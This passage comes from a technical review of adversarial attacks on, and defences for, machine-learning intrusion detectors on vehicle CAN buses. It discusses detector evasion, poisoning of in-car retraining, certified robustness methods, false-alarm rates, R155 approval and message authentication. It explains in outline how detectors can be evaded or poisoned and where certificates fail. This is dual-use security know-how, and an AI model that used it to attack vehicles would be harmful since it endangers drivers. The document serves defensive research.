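The extra condition may make such frames rare, or it may barely hinder the attacker. Finding out which requires an adaptive attack that searches for frames meeting both conditions.

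Neither CAN study tested an attack designed to evade both the screen and the detector. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani assume that the attacker knows the type of detector and its input features, but they built their examples to fool only a surrogate of the detector. They discuss attackers who tamper with the screen's training data or internal workings, but not one who leaves the screen intact and crafts inputs to pass it. Devos and colleagues also used examples that targeted only the ensemble, and they warn that their method may inspire new ways of making adversarial examples.

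Aliyu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the screen and either combines examples from several methods or hides them among normal traffic. Both tactics weakened the test in at least some mixtures. The researchers did not try examples designed to keep the discrepancy small.

Results on images give little reason to expect these screens to withstand attack. Aliyu and colleagues took both the batch test and the extra label from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse and colleagues, 2017). Carlini and Wagner evaded both methods that year, along with eight others. The screen based on leaves came later and works differently, so that result does not settle whether it could also be evaded.

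### Checking new training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data a detector learns from, which is called data poisoning. This matters for detectors that keep training in the car, because they usually treat any traffic on the bus as normal.

Rajapaksha's detector of this kind is a recurrent network that predicts each identifier from the five before it and the five after it. It raises an alarm when too many identifiers in a tenth of a second are improbable. A short recording misses many legitimate sequences because there are so many of them. With about half an hour of initial training, the detector raised false alarms on 7% to 21% of normal windows in tests on ROAD. Further training of its last layer on a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) reduced that to 0.1% or less.

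The same process makes the detector vulnerable to poisoning. Rajapaksha simulated an attacker who injects extra frames during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept the disturbed sequences. In one test, retraining on an hour of clean traffic raised the average F1 from 93.7% to 98.8%, but only to 97.3% when one frame in a thousand was forged. Larger shares of forged frames lowered the score further, while one in 4,000 had no measurable effect.

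The screen relies on groups of identifiers whose frame counts per minute vary together. In one minute of a recording, for example, one identifier appeared 5,993 times and another 40 times, and in a later minute the counts were 3,600 and 24. The ratio was about 150 both times. Rajapaksha sorted the 106 identifiers into three groups by how closely their counts moved together, and for each minute divided every count by the smallest in its group.

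To judge whether a minute's ratios are normal, the screen uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of ratios for a group, μ is the average list in normal traffic, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each ratio varies and how the ratios vary together. Ordinary distance ignores these patterns. Suppose two ratios each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A minute in which both are 1 above average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, the Mahalanobis distance is about 4.5, although the ordinary distance is the same in both cases.

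Rajapaksha set limits for each group from normal traffic. If any group falls outside its limits, the screen discards the whole minute before retraining. It also removes frames with identifiers that the car doesn't use. The table compares the screen with two simpler methods that use the same ratios, one that adds them up and one that reconstructs them with an autoencoder. The poisoned minutes contained extra frames under one of two frequently sent identifiers. Where results differed between the two identifiers, the table gives both.

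| Screen | Clean minutes discarded | Missed, 0.025% of frames forged | Missed, 0.05% forged | Missed, 0.1% forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratios | 22% | 78% | 12% / 78% | 2% |
| Autoencoder | 18% | 78% | 2% / 78% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

The Mahalanobis screen missed nearly all of the lightest poisoning, but that poisoning was too weak to harm the detector. The other two screens caught 22% of it but discarded about as many clean minutes, so they did little better than guessing. The Mahalanobis screen caught every poisoned minute in which an identifier had gone silent for a tenth of a second or more.

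The screen discarded none of the 60 clean minutes in the test, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of wrongly discarded minutes of up to about 5%. Such errors would be a nuisance rather than a danger because they would only remove training data. However, the lost minutes might contain the unusual driving that the detector most needs to learn. Rajapaksha acknowledges that the screen could discard normal traffic that differs a lot from the rest.

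The screen adds about 8 seconds of work for each minute of traffic. Retraining already took 90 seconds per minute of traffic on the Raspberry Pi, so the whole process cannot keep up with live traffic and has to work from stored data.

Rajapaksha discusses but does not simulate an attacker who knows about the screen. Such an attacker would have to raise or lower the counts of a whole group in proportion. Rajapaksha argues that this would be difficult because low-priority frames must wait for the bus, and that a cap on the total count could expose an attempt. A masquerade attack would not change any counts, so the screen would miss it. This matters little for a detector that reads only identifiers, provided the order of frames also stays the same, but a payload detector retrained in the car would learn the forged values.

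## Certified robustness

Researchers tested all the defences described so far by attacking them, so a good result may only mean that the attacks were weak. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change within a stated budget alters the model's output, whatever the attacker knows and whatever method they use.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The label must be correct because a proof about a mislabelled input guarantees only that the label stays wrong. Accuracy under attack can't fall below certified accuracy at the same budget, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out. If a model has 60% accuracy under the best known attack and 40% certified accuracy, its true robust accuracy is between the two.

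### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used certificate comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It works with any classifier f, because it uses only the labels that f gives:

1. Make many copies of the input x and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
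2. Run f on a small batch of copies (100 in their experiments) and note the most common label.
3. Run f on a much larger batch of new copies (100,000) and count how often that label comes up. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the bound is too high at most once in a thousand times.
4. If p is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise return the label and the radius

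R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The majority label stays the same for every altered input x′ whose Euclidean distance from x is less than R. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so f itself may still misclassify x′.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the evidence. Moving x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Of all the classifiers that give the label to a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share afterwards is

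Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). No other classifier can do worse, so the proof needs no information about how f works.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and a detector that reads values scaled from 0 to 1 labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of a forged input malicious. The lower bound p on the true share is about 0.9865, and Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, so R = σΦ⁻¹(p) is about 0.55. An attacker could change one value by 0.55, or four values by 0.27 each, without changing the majority label.

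If all the copies had received the same label, R would have been 0.80 with 10,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000. The number of copies therefore caps the radius, even for a model that never changes its answer. Increasing σ raises the cap but makes the copies harder to classify, so f usually has to be trained on noisy examples. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. With four times as much noise, they reached 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.0, with 44% clean accuracy.

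### Proofs without sampling

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in a neural network could take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, and the budget allows a to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The unit's value then lies between 0.9 and 1.9. The next layer starts from these ranges, and so on to the network's output. The input is certified if the correct label's score is higher than every other label's even in the worst case.

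The ranges are usually too wide. One unit may reach its lowest value when b is 0.3 and another when b is 0.1, but the next layer treats both lowest values as possible at once. The excess grows with depth, so a robust network can fail the test. CROWN-IBP reduces the excess by expressing the bounds as linear functions of the input, and trains the network to keep them narrow. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical recipe, in which the perturbation budget grows from zero to its full size over the first half of training.

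A related approach limits how fast the whole network's output can change with its input. If the sign of a two-label network's output f(x) gives the label, and f changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, then no change to x smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the label. Computing this bound takes one run of the model, and the guarantee is deterministic.

Tree ensembles can be verified exactly, because each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs and gives every input in it the same score. Suppose a detector adds the scores of two trees and labels a frame malicious if the total is positive. The first tree gives −1 if a value is below 98 and +2 otherwise. The second gives −1 if the same value is above 103 and +2 otherwise. If the attacker can move the value anywhere from 95 to 105, each tree can give −1, and adding the two minima gives −2. But no value is both below 98 and above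 103, so the true minimum is +1 and the detector always catches the frame. Exact verification checks only the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. Devos and colleagues' count for only eight small trees suggests that the number of such combinations can grow very quickly with the number of trees.

### Results on images

Certified accuracy on images is still well below clean accuracy. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, against clean accuracy of 85.4%, and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, against 72.3%. These figures are higher than those of all the methods it compared. It also reports certifying 8.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25. The standard formula can't give that radius with any practical number of copies, so either the guarantee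 rests on a different calculation or the figure is wrong.

According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, still lead on ImageNet but run 9 to 12 times slower than the method it proposes. Networks that limit how fast their output can change with their input have grown fastest in size. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1. Research on bound propagation still commonly uses a seven-layer network.

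The certified budgets are also small. The test behind Bunzel's ImageNet figures allows every pixel value to change by up to 4 steps out of 255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest such change has a Euclidean length of about 6.1, roughly four times the radius of 1.5 at which the best smoothed model certifies a third of images.

### BARS and network traffic

The closest published work to vehicles concerns ordinary computer networks. A single radius suits images because all pixels are the same kind of quantity, but traffic records mix packet counts, durations and sizes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, gave each feature its own amount of noise. In the simpler of their two versions, feature i receives noise scaled by a weight wᵢ, and its guaranteed range becomes

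rᵢ = wᵢ · R₀

where R₀ is the ordinary radius for σ = 1. An algorithm sets the relative weights by pushing noisy copies towards the detector's decision boundary from both sides. A second algorithm then scales all the weights together to make the average radius as large as possible.

BARS was applied to three neural-network detectors. Kitsune learns normal traffic with a group of autoencoders, CADE flags traffic unlike any class it knows, and ACID sorts traffic into known classes. The table gives the average certified radius for one kind of traffic per detector and the average time per input on a graphics card. The BARS column uses the more flexible version, which also varies the shape of the noise.

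| Detector and traffic | Plain smoothing | BARS | CROWN-IBP | α-CROWN (near-exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, normal | 0.195 (13 ms) | 0.421 (20 ms) | 0.281 (194 ms) | 0.300 (14 s) |
| CADE, normal | 0.0088 (0.5 ms) | 0.0229 (1.1 ms) | 0.0080 (6 ms) | 0.0085 (0.6 s) |
| ACID, password guessing | 0.111 (3 ms) | 0.151 (4 ms) | Not applicable | Not applicable |

BARS gave the largest average radius in every row. Some of that advantage may have little practical value, because the measure averages over features. A feature that the detector ignores can tolerate a huge amount of noise, which raises the average, but altering that feature would not help an attacker.

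The Kitsune result also protects against false alarms rather than evasion. Wang and colleagues did not certify inputs that Kitsune labelled malicious, so the guarantee is only that small changes to normal traffic will not trigger an alert. ACID's certificates do cover attack traffic.

After retraining on the noisy copies, CADE's false-alarm rate fell from 3.5% to 1.9%, with no missed attacks. For ACID, the success rate of PGD on password-guessing traffic fell from 100% to 40%, but a second attack using a generative network still succeeded 85% of the time. These results are consistent with the certificates, because the attacks could change every feature by up to 0.2 and the average certified radius was only 0.151.

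An attacker can also leave the guaranteed region by changing the traffic itself. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) introduced an attack whose changes include inserting packets, and the attack kept a high success rate against BARS on eight datasets. One extra packet can change several features by a large amount at once. The paper suggests limiting the number of inserted packets instead of the distance between feature values.

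In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a certificate that jointly covers padding, delays and inserted packets. They report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six traffic models and two datasets.

### Smoothing discrete and mixed inputs

For inputs such as words or categories, smoothing has some probability of replacing each item at random, instead of adding a number to it. The label is then guaranteed to stay the same if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of items, such as two, whatever the new values are.

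Records that combine numbers and categories need a proof that covers both. A guarantee for the numbers assumes that the categories stay the same, and vice versa, so an attacker who stays within both limits may still succeed by changing both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a proof and tests it on census records with a linear classifier. The method certified more than 30% of records at a radius of 1.9 when the attacker could change no categories, but none beyond a radius of 0.75 when the attacker could change two.

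Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, added noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, 14 to 27 depending on the dataset. The detectors were two large language models that read each record as text. The table shows certified accuracy at a radius large enough to cover a change of 0.05 in all of these features at once.

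| Dataset | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 3.0% | 3.6% |

Training on noisy records mattered more than the choice of features. When Li added the noise to the same number of randomly chosen features, the results changed by no more than two points on average. On RT-IoT2022, doubling the number of noisy copies per training record raised certified accuracy at the smaller radius of 0.05 from 10% or less to 76% and 69%.

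Some of the features an attacker can set are on/off flags. Switching one is a change of 1, well outside the radii behind the table (about 0.19 to 0.26), so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who switches a flag. Li nevertheless considers the guarantee conservative for flags, because no attacker within the radius can switch one.

### No certificate for a CAN detector

Nobody appears to have published a robustness certificate for a CAN detector. The closest CAN studies, such as Longari and colleagues', measure robustness by running attacks. Existing certificates fit CAN traffic poorly for several reasons.

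A certified radius limits how far the values in a CAN frame can change, but under the frame's domain constraints, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the car. The radius also cannot be large where forged and genuine traffic are close. If a forged speed reading differs from a genuine one by 10 units and the detector labels both correctly, their radii cannot add up to more than 10, because a reading within both ranges would need two labels. The same limit applies when the radius counts changed bytes. If a forged frame differs from a normal one in a single byte, a guarantee that the forged frame is still detected after any one-byte change would also cover the normal frame, so the detector would raise a false alarm on normal traffic.

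Smoothing remains valid for discrete payloads because the detector can round the noisy values as its first step, but the certified radius can be too small to cover any altered payload. For a detector that reads payload bits, the smallest possible change is one flipped bit, a distance of 1. With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies gives a radius of only 0.95. Raising σ to 1 could cover up to 14 flipped bits, but rounding would then give the wrong value for about 31% of the bits in the noisy copies.

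Many CAN detectors also read sequences. If an attacker adds one frame at the start of a 40-frame window, the later frames shift by one place, so nearly every value in the window can change. Wang and colleagues state that BARS cannot be used on sequence data because the guarantee would need a different proof. The certificate from Yan and colleagues covers inserted packets, but they tested it on network flows, not on a bus where frames follow a fixed schedule.

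Smoothing is also slow. BARS took between 1 and 20 milliseconds per input in the table above, on a graphics card far more powerful than an ECU. That is about 10 to 180 times the 112 microseconds between frames on a full-speed CAN bus. Certifying recorded traffic in advance would not avoid this delay, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote, which the detector in the car would still have to compute for every frame.

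A vote can use fewer copies if it does not have to calculate a radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues cut the time per image from 110 seconds to 0.15 seconds by using 100 copies, but the model then abstained on 12% of images. They note that an attacker can deliberately cause abstentions, which a detector has to treat as either alarms or normal traffic.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the model runs with a calculation, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The calculation treats most of the network as linear near the input and approximates the distribution of its outputs, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those approximations. Networks with a limited rate of change don't need voting over noisy copies of the input, but their guarantee is still expressed as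 a distance from the input.

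## False alarms, computing limits and vehicle approval

Many drawbacks of a defence, including the milliseconds that certification takes, would hardly matter on a web server but do matter in a car. If a web server's detector blocks a genuine request, the customer can reload the page. Staff can investigate the alarm, add computers when traffic grows and withdraw a faulty model the same day. In a car, a wrong decision can affect the brakes, the detector runs on hardware that the manufacturer chose years earlier, and the only person present is a driver who cannot tell a genuine payload from a forged one.

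### How many false alarms an hour

A CAN bus carries so much traffic that even a very low error rate produces many false alarms. The raw Kia Soul recording that Dang and colleagues used holds 3,713,146 frames over about 1,904 seconds, which is roughly 1,950 frames a second, or 7 million an hour. Hossain and Moriano tested their detectors on 450,554 normal frames, and the table applies two of their error rates to the Kia's traffic.

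| Detector | False alarms in the test | Rate | At 1,950 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 384 | 0.085% | About 6,000 an hour |
| Extra trees | 929 | 0.206% | About 14,500 an hour |

This calculation uses error rates from the ROAD car on its dynamometer and traffic from the Kia. It also counts every wrongly flagged frame as a separate alarm because these detectors classify each frame individually, whereas a real product would group flagged frames.

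A detector could raise an alarm only when it flags at least three frames in a block of 100, which is about a twentieth of a second of traffic. This would cut the neural network's false alarms from 6,000 an hour to about seven if its errors were independent, but they are unlikely to be. Hossain and Moriano's detectors use only the payload, so they always give identical payloads the same label. If a frequently sent reading settles on a value that the detector wrongly flags, every frame carrying it is another error, and this rule merges those errors into one long alarm instead of removing them. The rule would also miss any attack that needs only one or two frames.

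Aloraini and Javed (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems*, report much lower false-alarm rates on the Car-Hacking dataset. Three of their five detectors raised no false alarms in 4,272,006 normal test frames, but the Kia's bus carries that many frames in 37 minutes. When a test of n independent frames finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which here means up to about five false alarms an hour.

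Suppose a manufacturer wants no more than one false alarm per car per year, and owners drive for an hour a day. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take about 1,100 hours of normal driving without a false alarm, however the detector groups its errors. The ROAD dataset has about three hours of normal traffic. A fleet of a million cars that exactly met the target would still produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

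Defences can raise the false-alarm rate. Viti's adversarially trained network flagged about 2% of the Chevrolet Spark's normal frames, which at the Kia's rate of traffic would be 40 false alarms a second. At that rate of traffic, a screen that rejects 0.1% of ordinary frames, as Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's did on the Genesis data, would reject about 7,000 an hour. Longari and colleagues warned that such increases could make an adversarially trained detector unusable. Losing one or two points of clean accuracy in exchange for robustness is reasonable on an image benchmark but can rule out a defence on a CAN bus.

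### False alarms that an attacker provokes

Most research on fooling CAN detectors is about hiding attacks, but Aloraini and Javed altered normal frames so that detectors would label them malicious. They trained a small neural network and four tree-based detectors to sort frames into normal traffic and four types of attack. They then altered all 14,237,958 normal frames in the dataset, including those used for training. Each alteration changed only the payload and was generated with FGSM, BIM, PGD or a method that searches for a path to a different leaf of a decision tree.

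The table shows the share of altered normal frames that each detector labelled malicious under the most successful of the four methods.

| Detector | False alarms on 4.27 million unaltered test frames | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 243 | 25% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 1 | 43% | 89% |
| Random forest | 0 | 55% | 66% |
| Extra trees | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| XGBoost | 0 | 46% | 49% |

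The decision tree raised one false alarm in over four million unaltered frames but flagged 89% of them after alteration. The neural network had the most false alarms on unaltered traffic and the fewest under attack, so clean performance did not predict performance under attack. The network's 39% false-alarm rate under attack may be too low, because FGSM, a single-step attack, did better against it than the iterative attacks BIM (25%) and PGD (8%). Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign.

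Hossain and Moriano used the same five kinds of model and the same two budgets, but their detectors never flagged more than 1.8% of altered normal frames. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Aloraini and Javed's detectors also read the identifier and the length code, and one of their methods was designed for decision trees, whereas Hossain and Moriano reused examples made on a neural network. The data probably matter too. Longari and colleagues found that signals in the Car-Hacking dataset are almost always constant, and a detector that has seen a byte take only one value in normal traffic may treat any other value as an attack.

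It is also debatable whether these are false alarms. An attacker has to send the altered frame, usually under a genuine ECU's identifier, so a detector that flags it has, in a sense, caught an intruder. Adversarial training that labels such frames "normal" therefore teaches the detector to accept forged messages whose values are slightly off. Zenden et al. and Viti avoided this by altering only malicious frames, but their detectors then got no training against provoked alarms.

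The danger an alarm poses depends on how the car responds. A detector that only records alarms for the manufacturer cannot stop an attack in progress or directly cause an accident. Marchiori and Conti describe a detector on the bus that could filter out malicious messages. Dang and colleagues built a similar system, in which a controller diverts suspect traffic to storage and alerts the driver when the detector finds an attack. That traffic is meant for the anti-lock, parking-brake and stability-control computers, so a false alarm could withhold genuine readings from the brakes. An attacker who cannot forge a convincing brake message might do similar harm by triggering the detector.

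Even without an attacker, such a system could intervene often. In one of Dang and colleagues' tests, the detector made one error on 190 windows, apparently a false alarm, which is a rate of about one in 95 normal windows. With a new window every second, that rate would cause about 38 wrongful diversions an hour. This estimate rests on a single error, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one to 200 an hour.

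Aloraini and Javed argue that inappropriate responses could be life-threatening. They tested only the detectors, not how a vehicle would respond to them, so the argument depends on what manufacturers would allow a detector to do. A manufacturer could limit the response to a warning light or a switch to a cautious driving mode. Either would reduce the harm from a false alarm, though drivers would learn to ignore frequent warnings.

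### Where a detector can run and how fast

Marchiori and Conti describe two places to run a detector. An ECU on the bus can act on messages directly but may have little computing power. A cloud detector can be much larger, but the car has to send it raw traffic over an active external connection. At the Kia's rate, identifiers and full payloads alone would come to about 70 megabytes an hour per car, or 70 terabytes a day for a million cars each driving an hour a day. A cloud detector also stops working when the car loses its signal, and it responds too late to block a message that other ECUs act on within milliseconds. It is better suited to spotting attacks across a fleet than to stopping one in a particular car.

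Dang and colleagues found that their system took an average of 7.76 milliseconds to respond to each message, with 5.36 spent sending the message, 1.60 running the detector and 0.80 diverting the traffic. For attack messages the total was 8.22 milliseconds. The ECUs in their recording typically send a message every 10 milliseconds, so the researchers conclude that the system can work without disrupting the vehicle.

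The margin is less secure than it looks. The test ran on GENI, a networking research testbed, with a software controller and a network switch standing in for parts of the car. The figures are averages, but a braking system has to meet its deadline every time. The 7.76 milliseconds cover only the processing. Each decision uses ten seconds of traffic, and the study gives no figure for the delay between the first forged message and the alarm. On an ordinary CAN bus, every ECU receives a frame at the same time as the detector, so a car could divert messages this way only if they passed through a switch or gateway first.

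The amount of computation depends heavily on the choice of model. Aloraini and Javed chose a small neural network partly because vehicles have limited computing resources. Its layer sizes imply about 1,100 parameters, so checking 1,950 frames a second takes about two million multiplications per second. Dang and colleagues' LSTM has about 77,000 parameters and uses nearly all of them at each time step, so a ten-second window of around 1,000 steps takes about 75 million multiplications. A microcontroller that performs 300 million multiplications a second would need a quarter of a second per window, or 25 message cycles. Checking one window a second would therefore use a quarter of its capacity.

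These constraints favour some defences over others. Adversarial training takes place before the car is sold and leaves the detector's running time unchanged, unless the task needs a bigger network. An ensemble of five similar models needs about five times as much computation as one. Randomised smoothing with 100 copies would take 160 milliseconds, or 16 message cycles, at the LSTM's measured speed if the copies ran one after another.

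The timings quoted so far come from laptops, graphics cards, a Raspberry Pi and a networked testbed. None of these is an automotive ECU, which has to work through heat, cold and vibration and often shares its processor with other functions. On a laptop, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's screen keeps up with a full-speed bus. A processor half as fast would take up to 148 microseconds per frame and fall behind, because frames arrive every 112 microseconds.

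### Keeping a detector up to date

A carmaker needs a detector for each model, because identifiers, signal layouts and message timing differ between models, whereas a web company can train one detector on its own traffic and replace it at any time. The carmaker knows its own signal layouts, but a supplier building the detector has to obtain them, and outside researchers have to infer them or rely on public files such as the one Dang and colleagues used for the Kia.

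CAN traffic also changes after a vehicle is sold. If a software update adds a message or alters how often an ECU sends one, the detector may raise alarms throughout the fleet on normal traffic that was missing from its training data. The manufacturer therefore has to update the detector along with the software. For a hardened detector, this means generating adversarial examples again, retraining, and attacking the new model to test whether the defence still works. The earlier evidence about false alarms no longer fully applies, because the retrained detector has a different decision boundary. A manufacturer that had collected 1,100 clean hours could replay the recordings, but it would need new ones for any traffic the update had changed.

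Some of this work could be done in the car, as with Rajapaksha's detector, which learns from its own vehicle's traffic. The detectors in a fleet would then become different from one another, so test results from one car would no longer apply to the others.

### What vehicle approval requires

The main legal rules are in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. A manufacturer must show that its cybersecurity processes and each vehicle type meet the regulation's requirements before an authority approves the type. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

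Several of the regulation's provisions are relevant to detectors. The manufacturer must take measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks on the vehicle, and must provide data for analysing them afterwards. It must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures before approval. The authority then tests a sample of these measures on a vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. An annex lists threats and corresponding measures, some worded more strongly than others.

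| Threat | Measure | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a CAN bus | Detect the attack and recover from it | "shall" |
| Malicious internal messages, such as CAN messages | Detect malicious internal messages or activity | "should be considered" |
| Messages from an untrusted source | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages received | "shall" |
| Theft of cryptographic keys | Security controls for storing keys | "shall" |

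Detecting a flood is thus a firmer requirement than detecting forged payloads. A simple timing rule can detect a flood, while most of the machine-learning detectors address forged payloads. The regulation does not mention machine learning or adversarial examples, and it sets no maximum rate of false alarms or missed attacks.

An authority could still ask for adversarial testing under the existing text. The manufacturer has to assess every relevant risk, not only the listed ones. If it relies on a machine-learning detector to reduce a risk, evasion of that detector is arguably a relevant risk too, and "appropriate and sufficient" testing would have to include it. Authorities must share their assessment methods and minimum performance levels with each other, so a demanding test could spread to other countries. But no authority has to introduce such a test, and a manufacturer can reasonably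 conclude that a detector satisfies the regulation if it catches attacks that have not been altered to evade it.

VicOne describes ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, as widely used to meet Regulation 155. The regulation refers to the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know about. It does not mention ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles. Regulation 155 therefore does not create a legal duty to follow either document's recommendations, including any on testing.

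After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority may accept the change or ask for further assessment and tests. Retraining the detector would plausibly count as one. The regulation has no separate rule for models that keep learning in the car, so it is unclear how a manufacturer would notify the authority of changes that differ between vehicles.

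The manufacturer must also confirm at least once a year that its protective measures still work. This would be a good time to test a machine-learning detector against newly published attacks. These duties continue after production ends, until no vehicles of the type remain in operation. Enforcement remains unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules, Germany asked in May 2026 what legal basis there is for duties after production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer closes down.

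According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and they must pass security requirements on to the suppliers that could introduce a risk. Suppliers make many ECUs, so a carmaker that wants a robust detector may have to write adversarial tests into its supplier contracts.

### Authenticating messages instead of detecting forgeries

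Many engineers would object that all this effort goes into the wrong remedy. Cryptography can supply the proof of sender that CAN frames lack. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises ECU software, specifies a method called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). The sender computes a short tag from the message, a counter and a secret key:

tag = MAC(key, identifier, payload, counter)

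MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver, which holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the frame if the two tags differ. The counter stops an attacker from replaying an old frame. CANsec applies similar protection in the bus controller for CAN XL, a newer version of CAN with much longer payloads.

Authentication has advantages over a learned detector. With a 24-bit tag, a forger without the key has one chance in about 17 million of guessing correctly, while Hossain and Moriano's decision tree missed 11% of malicious frames even before anyone altered them to evade detection. Adversarial examples do not help the forger, because the check has no learned boundary to search and changing even one payload bit requires a new tag. Genuine frames pass the check unless something goes wrong, such as a counter losing synchronisation. A manufacturer designing a new car therefore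 has good reason to put authentication first.

On classical CAN, the method's 24-bit tag and eight bits of the counter take up half of an eight-byte payload, so the manufacturer has to shorten messages or send more of them. The method also doesn't prevent flooding, because a high-priority frame gets access to the bus before any receiver can check it.

Older vehicles are harder to protect because every ECU that sends or receives a protected message needs the key, secure storage for it and enough computing power to check tags on time. For cars and other four-wheeled vehicles whose type was first approved before July 2024, Regulation 155 lets a manufacturer substitute another measure if the listed one is technically infeasible. A detector only has to listen, so in principle it could protect a car whose ECUs cannot handle keys. The rules for adding one later are still being developed. In April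 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed a way to approve separate devices and their installation in vehicles that already have approval.

The more basic limit of authentication is that it proves a message came from a holder of the key, not that its contents are true. An attacker who takes over the engine ECU can send false speed readings with valid tags. Because SecOC commonly uses one shared key for the sender and its receivers, a compromised receiver could also forge the sender's messages. An attacker might extract a key as well, a threat that UNECE requires manufacturers to consider. In Longari and colleagues' study, the attacker already controls an ECU on the bus, so authentication would not necessarily stop the attacks tested.

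A car with authentication may therefore still need a detector, but the detector's job would be harder. The tags would stop most forged frames from devices without a key, including many that detectors catch easily. The remaining attacks would be plausible false values sent on schedule by ECUs with valid keys. For example, a compromised ECU could send old readings with fresh counters and valid tags, much like the replayed traffic that Longari and colleagues' detectors mostly missed. Attacks would also be rarer, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false unless its false-alarm rate also fell.
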